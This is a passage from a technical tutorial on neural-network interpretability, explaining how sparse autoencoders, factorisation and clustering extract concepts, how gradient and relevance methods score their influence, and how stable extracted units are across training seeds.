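| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with the biased network, but its lead on the leaves task was small. On the foxes task, which tested complicated mistakes, people did better with no explanation. Concepts that reveal a simple bias may therefore help little with understanding subtler errors.

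### Factorising a language model's activations

NMF requires non-negative activations, but language models often have negative ones. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, therefore used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows negative values in the directions but not in the weights that combine them. They also set all but the largest entries of each direction to zero, so each direction involves only a small group of neurons.

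With 100 units per layer, more than three quarters of the units responded more strongly to sentences written to express their label than to neutral ones. This was about as good as large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with the same number of units and the same training data. The units were also better than the public SAEs at steering the model's text towards a concept. However, Shafran and colleagues tested each unit at a range of strengths and with both signs, and counted only the best result, so the steering scores show how well a unit works after tuning.

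Factorising the directions themselves merged units for JavaScript and Python into one for programming. CRAFT instead splits broad concepts into narrower ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE trains a small network to calculate the weights in one step, so it doesn't need an optimisation for each new input. It is practical for dictionaries with thousands or even millions of units. For an activation z, the weight of unit i and the reconstruction are

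cᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · z + bᵢ) and ẑ = b₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ….

The standard version minimises

Σ [‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ],

where the outer sum runs over the training activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used for Claude 3 Sonnet, keeps most weights at zero. The directions dᵢ have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions.

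A Top-K SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest weights, so a unit's activity also depends on the other units. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a unit can detect its concept and still be dropped because k others have higher scores. Raising k keeps more units active, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, on CLIP activations with 1,024 units, units generally matched human-labelled concepts best when k was 16 or 32, and that larger values usually made the match worse.

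An SAE can describe an activation with few units and still fail to separate its concepts. Suppose an SAE has directions of length 1 for "striped" and "red", and b₀ is zero. Reconstructing the striped red object at (4, 4) takes a weight of 3.2 on each, or 6.4 in total. A single "striped red" unit pointing at the object takes a weight of only 5.66. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single unit has the lower penalty. If the combination is common and the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a combined unit, which is the same problem that clusters have. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a "red triangle" unit replaces separate units for "red" and "triangle".

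### Dead, split and absorbed units

A dead unit is inactive on every input. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no units were dead for the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

They traced the difference to neurons with large, nearly constant outputs. If a neuron's output is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a unit whose initial weight for that neuron is −0.01 starts with a score near −10. No input can raise the score above zero, so the unit is dead, meaning it is never active and training doesn't adjust its weights. A unit with a weight of +0.01 is active on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the mean activation relative to the variation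 around it strongly predicted the share of units that were dead before training.

The remedy is to subtract the mean activation first. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of units dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a more common remedy, which is to train dead units to reconstruct whatever the active ones leave out. Simon and colleagues found that this second remedy helps in moderate cases but not in the worst ones.

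A split concept has several narrow units and no general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate units for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts further. Splitting may be harmless because a user can group the units again, as with the separate clusters for wavy and calm ocean.

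Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a unit in the language model Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A unit for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" unit lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, but not when the "starts with S" part of its direction was removed first. The "short" unit had therefore taken over the information about the letter.

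The sparsity penalty explains this absorption because it favors a lower total weight. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. On the word "short", two separate units have a total weight of 2, while one unit pointing between the directions has a weight of only 1.41. The merged unit is accurate only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered four independent properties perfectly, but absorbed one of them when another occurred only together with it.

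They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active units. An absorbed unit is unreliable for detecting its concept because it misses particular cases, and its strongest examples don't reveal this because they all fit its name. *C²R* (2026) tries to reduce both splitting and absorption by penalising SAEs for spreading one concept over several units.

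### Clustering the differences between activations

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) returns to k-means but clusters the differences between activations. Subtracting a red object at (1, 4) from the striped red one at (4, 4) gives (3, 0), because the red part cancels and only the stripes remain. Subtracting a striped object at (4, 1) instead gives (0, 3), which leaves the red. Other differences mix the two concepts. For example, (4, 1) minus (1, 4) is (3, −3), or "striped rather than red", as in PCA.

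The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so the method samples only as many pairs as there are inputs, using each input once on each side of the subtraction. It then clusters the differences and uses the centroids as concept directions. An activation's concept scores are its projections onto these directions, so several can be high at once. Unlike NMF and SAEs, the method isn't designed to reconstruct the activation.

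Ordinary k-means gave many nearly identical directions, because differences that are close to zero on most inputs and very large on a few dominated the distances. Cornet and colleagues therefore give each difference d a weight of 1 divided by its skewness, which is

the mean of (s − s̄)³, divided by σ³,

where s is the projection d · z of an input's activation z, and s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over all inputs. If s is 1 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest, the skewness is 2.7 and the weight is 0.38. If s is 1 for only a hundredth of them, the skewness is 9.8 and the weight is 0.10. When the skewness is negative, the method reverses the difference.

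On CLIP activations of paintings, the weighting raised the effective rank of the 6,144 units from 18 to 124, compared with 96 for a Top-K SAE. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions among the units, so the weighted method's units are much more varied than those of plain k-means, though many still overlap.

The method also has a link to linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of separating two labelled classes. That analysis uses the direction

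(Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the class means and Σ_A and Σ_B describe how each class spreads around its mean. If both classes spread equally in all directions, this points the same way as μ_A − μ_B. Cornet and colleagues treat each activation in a pair as the mean of its own class, so the best direction is the difference between the two. A single activation is a noisy estimate of a mean, but clustering averages many similar differences. A version that allowed for unequal spread gave no better results.

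The test of the units used 874 labelled attributes of images, texts and sounds, such as a painting's artist or a word's part of speech. For each attribute, it selected the single unit that predicted the attribute with the lowest loss. The method of clustering differences had the lowest loss of all the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. An SAE variant whose directions must be averages of real activations did best on four of the other seven.

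The comparison may favour clustering, because the SAEs learned 6,144 units from relatively small datasets. But SAEs that other teams had already trained did worse on all seven tasks where Cornet and colleagues tried them. The test also uses labels to pick the best unit, so it doesn't show that a user could find that unit without labels.

They then repeated each extraction with different seeds and measured how well each unit correlated with its best match in another run, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares clustering differences with a standard SAE for the five model-dataset pairs whose dataset has only one set of labels.

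| Model and data | Consistency, SAE | Consistency, differences | Loss, SAE | Loss, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.821 | 0.0264 | 0.0128 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.603 | 0.789 | 0.0220 | 0.0055 |
| DeBERTa, film reviews | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.6893 | 0.6849 |
| BART, film reviews | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.5983 | 0.5974 |
| AST, sounds | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.0177 | 0.0164 |

The standard SAE was more consistent in five of the nine comparisons, usually by a small margin, but it recovered the attributes less well on nearly every task. An SAE can be highly consistent even when its units are useless. With BART on film reviews, another SAE variant had a consistency of 0.996, yet its best unit predicted whether a review was positive with a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing.

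### Choosing between clusters and a dictionary

Hard clusters are enough when one property dominates each activation, as with many word senses and small image patches, or when the user only wants an overview of the inputs in a dataset. K-means is quick, and its centroids are easy to compare with real examples. But if many activations are as far from every centroid as the striped red object was, and sums of two or three centroids reproduce them well, those activations probably combine concepts that the clusters don't separate.

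A dictionary is necessary when the user wants to know which concepts occur together, or to change one without changing the others. To find out whether a network still recognises the striped red object without its stripes, a researcher can set the striped weight to 0 and keep the red weight at 0.71. A cluster label doesn't allow this. NMF is a sensible start when a few dozen or a few hundred units are enough, and an SAE suits a much larger number. Absorption doesn't show up in the examples that activate an SAE's unit, so a user who cares about missed cases needs to test the unit on examples that ought to activate it.

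## Using gradients to find which concepts affect the output

A network can represent a concept without using it. Suppose an activation has one number for stripes, z₁, and one for grass, z₂, and the remaining layers compute the score for "zebra" as 2z₁. A classifier can detect grass perfectly from z₂, but changing z₂ doesn't change the score. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a "grass" unit may help to reconstruct the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard even if the network doesn't need the grass to recognise the dog.

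Clustering and dictionary learning find units that describe the activations well. Researchers usually start with gradients to find which of these units affect the output.

### Gradients and directional derivatives

Let y be an output of the network, usually the logit for one class. The gradient of y with respect to an activation z, written ∇y, has one number per neuron, which is how fast y changes as that neuron's value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. For y = z₁z₂, the gradient is (z₂, z₁). At z = (4, 3) it is (3, 4), so raising z₁ by 0.01 raises y by 0.03.

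The directional derivative is the rate at which y changes when the activation moves along a concept direction v of length 1:

S = ∇y · v.

One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Testing each direction then takes only one dot product with that gradient, so a researcher can test thousands of directions on the same input.

### TCAV and the choice of negative examples

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the vectors themselves, applies the directional derivative to a whole class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which moving towards the concept raises the class's logit:

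TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S > 0) / (number of inputs in the class).

Suppose a network scores the class "striped red object" as y = z₁z₂, where z₁ rises with stripes and z₂ with redness. Subtracting a random object's activation, (1, 1), from a striped object's, (4, 1), gives (3, 0), so the direction for "striped against random" is (1, 0). Subtracting a red object's activation, (1, 4), instead gives (3, −3), so the direction for "striped against red" is (1, −1). The table shows the derivatives of y along these directions for four objects in the class. Scaling (1, −1) to length 1 would not change the derivatives' signs.

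| Activation | Gradient | Along (1, 0) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 4 | −1 |
| (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| TCAV score | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With random negatives, stripes appear to matter for every object, but with red negatives they appear to help half the time. Both results are correct. Red negatives give the direction (1, −1), and moving along it adds stripes but also removes red, so y rises only if the object has more red than stripes. A TCAV score therefore means little unless the reader knows the negative examples. Kim and colleagues often used related concepts as negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped", so those scores measure the effect of stripes relative to other textures.

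To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors for a concept, each with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A vector that separates two random sets is as likely to point one way as the other, and reversing a vector turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so meaningless vectors should average about 0.5. In one layer, the test rejected a "dotted" concept that had a high score for zebras. *FastCAV* reduces the computation needed for these repetitions and led to similar conclusions when used for TCAV.

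Passing the test doesn't show that a concept has a large effect. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The score also doesn't depend on the size of each derivative, so a concept that slightly raises every logit scores 1.0. "Striped against red" has a score of 0.5 and would fail the test, even though moving along that direction changes y for all four objects.

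Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could also measure without it. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions in each training set. They then measured how much each network relied on the image by testing its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of the important pixels identified the more important cue, image or caption, only 52% of the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

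TCAV also helped find what may have caused errors in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, possibly because it relied on aneurysms. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for mild cases, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade.

### Scores for a single input

A researcher can also score how much each unit of a dictionary contributed to one prediction. Fel and colleagues adapted several methods for scoring pixels to do this. The simplest is gradient times activation, which multiplies the directional derivative by the unit's weight:

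cᵢ (∇y · dᵢ).

Each concept's score is its weight times the gradient, so an absent concept scores zero. The method assumes that the gradient would stay the same if the weight fell to zero, which is often false. If y = z₁z₂, with z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 3, and each neuron counts as one concept, then both concepts score 4 × 3 = 12. The scores add up to 24, although the output is only 12.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input. For images, the baseline may be a black picture. For concepts, Fel and colleagues start with all the weights at zero and end at the reconstructed activation ẑ:

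cᵢ ∫₀¹ ∇y(αẑ) · dᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient at a fraction α of the way is (3α, 4α), which averages to (1.5, 2). The scores are 4 × 1.5 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. They add up to 12, the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

The equal split depends on the path being a straight line. If the path first raises the stripes from 0 to 4 and then the red from 0 to 3, y stays at zero until the red appears, so red gets all 12. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each one fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The straight line is a sensible convention because it treats the two concepts alike, but the network's behaviour doesn't require it.

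### Sobol indices

CRAFT ranks its concepts without gradients. Fel and colleagues chose this approach because large networks have noisy gradients, and the directional derivatives get noisier the further the layer is from the output. CRAFT multiplies each concept weight by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, runs the remaining layers, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is

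E[Var(y | all m except mᵢ)] / Var(y).

The numerator is the average variance of the output when only mᵢ can change. For an output of 2z₁ + z₂ at (4, 3), the masked output is 8m₁ + 3m₂, and the indices are 64/73 ≈ 0.88 and 9/73 ≈ 0.12. For z₁z₂, the masked output is 12m₁m₂ and both indices are 4/7 ≈ 0.57. These last two indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the concepts counts towards both.

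*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that on more than 100,000 images, Sobol indices gave better estimates of which concepts matter, both when concepts were removed and when they were added. But the indices require many runs of the remaining layers and have no sign. An output of 8m₁ − 3m₂ gives the same indices as 8m₁ + 3m₂, so a user can't tell from them whether a concept counts for or against the class.

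### When the remaining layers are linear

In many classifiers, the logit is a linear function of the activation in the last layer before the output, y = W · z + b. Each concept unit therefore adds an exact amount to the logit, as in Steerling-8B, and here that amount is cᵢ (W · dᵢ). Fel and colleagues proved that in this case four methods rank the concepts in the best possible order for removing or adding them one at a time. The methods are gradient times activation; integrated gradients; occlusion, which sets one weight to zero and measures the drop in y; and RISE, which averages y over random masks that leave the concept in place. For all four, the summed scores of random groups of concepts also correlate perfectly with the drop in y from removing each group.

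The first three methods give the contribution itself, and RISE gives a number that increases with it. The plain gradient, W · dᵢ, isn't on the list because it ignores how strongly the concept is present. It is also the same for every input, so a TCAV score in this layer can only be 0 or 1. Sobol indices aren't on the list either, because here they are proportional to the squared contributions, so a concept that subtracts 3 from the logit ranks above one that adds 2.

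The proof applies to the reconstructed activation, which only approximates the original, so a ranking can be optimal for the reconstruction and still miss part of what the network uses. The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers. Fel and colleagues found that importance scores in ResNet-50 generally became more faithful in blocks closer to the output. But late layers can also merge concepts, so the layer with the most reliable scores may not have the clearest units.

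### Clustering relevance maps

Scores for single inputs can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. If a researcher clusters inputs by what the network relied on, each cluster contains inputs that the network handles similarly, even if their activations differ.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, clustered maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. If neuron i contributed qᵢⱼ to neuron j, whose contributions add up to qⱼ, then i receives the relevance

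Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / qⱼ) Rⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with relevance 3 that received 4 from one input and 2 from another passes back 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. In common networks without bias terms, one version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

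Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a map for each picture, shrank the maps to the same size and grouped them using spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between maps. They used large gaps between successive eigenvalues, which the algorithm computes from those similarities, to tell how many clusters were well separated. In a standard photo collection, they found four strategies for the class "horse". The classifier relied on horses and riders in one cluster, and on hurdles and similar surroundings in another. It relied on a copyright tag in the other two, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

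About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out made the classifier fail to recognise the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This classifier was an older type of image model. A deep network trained on the same pictures did not rely on the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually a plain blue continuation of the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by hand.

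The tag probably formed two clusters because pixel maps record where the relevant region is, and shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same shape puts the tag in different places. The user also has to work out from the maps what the network detected in that region.

### Concept relevance propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) splits the relevance map into one map per concept. The method runs LRP back from the output but, at a chosen layer, keeps only one channel's relevance and sets the rest to zero. The resulting map shows where in the picture that channel's concept contributed to the answer, and adding up its values gives the concept's total contribution.

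One way to show what a channel stands for is to choose example pictures in which it had the highest relevance for a class, instead of the highest activation. Relevance and activation can differ considerably. In one image network, four channels were active on buttons and keys in pictures of laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. The fourth was active but had no relevance for that class, though it was relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Clustering these channels by their activations would put all four in one group and hide these differences.

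In a user study, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a network's answer. With concept relevance propagation, they recognised an influence 89% of the time and its absence 73% of the time. The best of the single-heatmap methods reached 75% and 53%. Participants who saw integrated gradients did no better than guessing (54% and 50%) but reported the highest confidence. Each group had only 25 people. Participants rated the concept explanations as the least clear.

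The method treats each channel as one concept, but some channels respond to several things. In principle, a researcher could apply it to clusters or dictionary directions instead.

### Prototypes of how a class is recognised

Concept scores can also replace pixel maps in the clustering. Fel and colleagues grouped pictures classified as lemons by the integrated-gradient scores of their concepts. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the sample. When the most important concept was "a pile of round, yellow objects", the network's classification was correct only 40% of the time. The grouping also helped explain mistakes, such as an orange that the network classified as a lemon because of its peel.

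In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) built prototypes from concept relevances. For each training picture of a class, they recorded the relevance of every channel in a layer. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to these relevances, which resembles k-means but also learns how far each cluster spreads in different directions. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class.

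The mixture gives each new prediction a likelihood, and subtracting the nearest prototype shows which concepts the prediction uses more or less than usual. For example, the prediction for one flamingo image relied more on water and less on red than usual. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most important concept in the prototype was a Chinese watermark. A separate group of unusual predictions came from images of cartons with cats in them, where features of the cat raised the score for "carton".

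Dreyer and colleagues also compared relevances with activations. They fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes and assigned new pictures to them. Relevances from LRP identified the correct class 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% for activations. This comparison probably favours relevances, because they are calculated for a particular class and so already reflect that class's weights. When Dreyer and colleagues removed the most important concepts, relevances were only slightly better than activations at identifying those concepts. Prototypes based on activations were somewhat more stable across subsets of the data.

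### Saturation, noise and randomised weights

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a concept that has already had its full effect. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with y = 1 − max(0, 1 − z). As z rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At z = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times activation both give the concept a score of zero. Integrated gradients correctly give it a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from z = 0 to z = 2 and 0 over the second, for an average of 0.5.

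Gradients can also change erratically between nearly identical activations. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Averaging along the path of integrated gradients also helps, but less.

An attribution can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested how maps changed when a network's weights were replaced with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input. Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

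In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores from the trained and randomised networks fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remains because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so a black background pixel gets zero whatever the gradient is. Concept scores that multiply by cᵢ have the same weakness, since a unit with a large weight can score highly even if the later layers are random. A researcher should therefore compare signed concept scores from the trained network with those from a randomised copy.

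*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps also kept the bird's structure after several blocks were randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that this need not be a fault. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact, so features that the lower layers don't respond to should stay irrelevant. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may also hardly change the output. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that maps of pure noise score very well on the test's usual similarity measure. When they blurred parts of the picture instead of randomising layers, LRP and guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

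Several members of this group helped develop LRP, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on that. The randomisation test gives good reason to distrust a map that stays the same for a completely random network, although it is a poor way to rank the methods whose maps do change.

### Removing the unit and measuring the change

A more direct check is to remove the concept and run the rest of the network. For a dictionary unit, the researcher replaces z with z − cᵢdᵢ, which leaves everything else in the activation unchanged, including whatever the dictionary missed. Each unit needs a separate run on each input, so with thousands of units it makes sense to pick candidates with gradients and then test only those by removal.

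Removing units one at a time can miss concepts when either one alone is enough to produce the output. For example, if y is z₁ + z₂ capped at 4 and the activation is (4, 4), removing either concept leaves y at 4, while removing both reduces it to 0. Integrated gradients would give each concept a score of 2. Removing related units together as well as separately helps detect this redundancy. Removal can also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, so it helps to remove other active units for comparison, as Garg and colleagues did with their codebook entries.

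Achtibat and colleagues tested a suspicious concept in the ImageNet class "safe" by removing the channels that responded to it. The relevance map for one picture highlighted a watermark across the middle, and several channels responded to its white strokes. The researchers set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another. The network's confidence in "safe" changed, but it could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction but wasn't essential to it.

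Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of the channels had high relevance. The channel detected similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, but also a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Removing the channel permanently could make the network worse at recognising pumas and webs, so they suggest limiting the correction to the affected classes.

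## Repeating the extraction to see whether the same concepts return

If another run of the same extraction method returns different units, a list of "the concepts this network uses" depends partly on chance. Removing a unit that detects watermarks can confirm that it affects the output, but doesn't show whether another run would find it.

### What to change and how to compare the results

Repeating the extraction tests different things depending on what the researcher changes. A new seed changes only the extraction's random choices, such as the starting centroids of k-means or the initial weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A new sample of data shows whether a unit depends on particular examples. Changing the number of units shows whether a concept still appears in a coarser or finer set, and changing the layer shows whether it is also present at other stages of processing. Retraining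 the encoder is the most demanding test, because a concept that still returns is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights.

Cosine similarity is useful only when two directions are defined over the same neurons. The twelfth neuron of a retrained network generally doesn't correspond to the twelfth neuron of the original, even if both networks use the same concepts. To compare these networks, the researcher can run the same inputs through both and check whether their units respond to the same inputs.

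Clusters need a comparison that ignores their numbering, because cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in another. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at pairs of inputs. Let A be the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first run, B the number in the second run, T the number that share a cluster in both, and N the number of all pairs. The index is

(T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

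AB/N is the average value of T when members are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones.

Take the six striped and red objects from the k-means example. With three clusters, the lowest total squared distance is 1.83, and k-means reaches it by keeping one group whole and splitting the other into a pair and a single object. Splitting the striped group is exactly as good as splitting the red one. Suppose one run splits the striped group and another splits the red group. Of the 15 pairs of objects, each run puts 4 in the same cluster: 3 from the whole group and 1 from the split group. Only 2 pairs share a cluster in both runs. Chance alone would give 4 × 4/15 = 1.07, so the index is

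(2 − 1.07) / (4 − 1.07) = 0.32.

With two clusters, both runs separate the striped objects from the red ones, and the index is 1.

One way to choose the number of clusters, k, is to repeat the clustering for several values and keep the value that gives the most stable results. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) described this method as popular. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) bases it on the principle that a meaningful clustering must be the only good one, up to small changes in the data. However, *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) calls the theoretical results on this approach mainly negative, because some proposed versions may not work as intended.

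Runs can agree perfectly even when the number of clusters doesn't suit the data. In the example with six objects, moving a striped object from (5, 1) to (5.5, 1) breaks the tie, so the best solution with three clusters always gives that object its own cluster. All runs that find this solution agree perfectly, but the objects hardly look more like three groups than before. A single cluster containing all the objects is also perfectly stable.

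Directions can be compared without any inputs, but the researcher has to decide which direction in one run to match with which in the other. Suppose one run finds directions at 0 and 50 degrees, and another finds directions at 30 and 80 degrees. The most similar pair is 50 and 30, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, but matching them leaves 0 paired with 80, at 0.17. Pairing 0 with 30 and 50 with 80 gives a similarity of 0.87 for both pairs. The Hungarian algorithm would choose this second matching because it finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

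Researchers then report either the average similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs above a cutoff, often 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach that similarity. Still, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched units can differ considerably.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They used activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 units and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

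Paulo and Belrose matched the SAEs twice, once by the vectors that compute the units' weights and once by the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a unit as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same unit in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42% of their units by this rule. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and SAEs with about 131,000 units, 30% were shared.

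The share of units with no match in any other run falls slowly as more runs are added. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, on average 35% of the units in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The curve they fitted to this share levels off above zero, which suggests that some units would stay unmatched after many more runs.

Some unmatched units were easy to interpret. One SAE had a unit for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A user with only the second SAE might conclude that the model has no such unit.

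The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of units or the number active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared more units across seeds than Top-K SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training loss, which has many local minima. The abrupt cutoff in Top-K may increase these differences, because a small change in one score can switch a unit on or off.

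A shared seed can also make SAEs learn similar units. Google DeepMind trained every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study find matching units in neighbouring layers. Anyone using public SAEs to test stability should therefore check that the SAEs were trained with different seeds.

### Which units return

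Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each unit separately in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and a different seed. A unit's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a unit whose similarity to it is at least 0.7.

The average rate was about 0.75, but relatively few units were close to it. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required the detecting vectors to match.

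Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off stable or unstable units and passed the altered reconstruction to the rest of GPT-2. Unstable units are active less often, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them. Even so, switching off the unstable units made GPT-2's predictions of the next token only slightly worse, while switching off the stable ones made them much worse. The unstable units often responded to fragments of words, punctuation or other surface details. The units that a new run is likely to lose therefore tend to matter little on average. One of them could still have a large effect on the few tokens where it is active, which could matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

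An unstable unit may also be one of several equally good ways to describe the same activations. Suppose one SAE has four units that lie along the axes of four neurons. Another has the units

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

Both SAEs can reproduce the activation (3, 1, 1, 1) exactly with the weights 3, 1, 1 and 1, so they have the same error and sparsity penalty on it. Yet none of their units match, because every unit in one has a similarity of either 0.5 or −0.5 to every unit in the other. The two sets of units do span the same four-dimensional space.

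Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80. Their units for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself fairly consistently.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The unstable units covered about 60% of the layer's dimensions, by a measure that gave 80% for the stable ones. This region was similar from run to run, but two regions that large must overlap a great deal anyway. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable units from their directions. It worked almost as well on an SAE with a different seed as on the one it was trained on.

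The type of SAE also matters. The table compares four types on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active units. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. A hierarchical Top-K SAE is trained to work with several values of k, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each unit.

| Type of SAE | Active units | Explained variance | Stable units | Unstable units |
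|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Hierarchical Top-K | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

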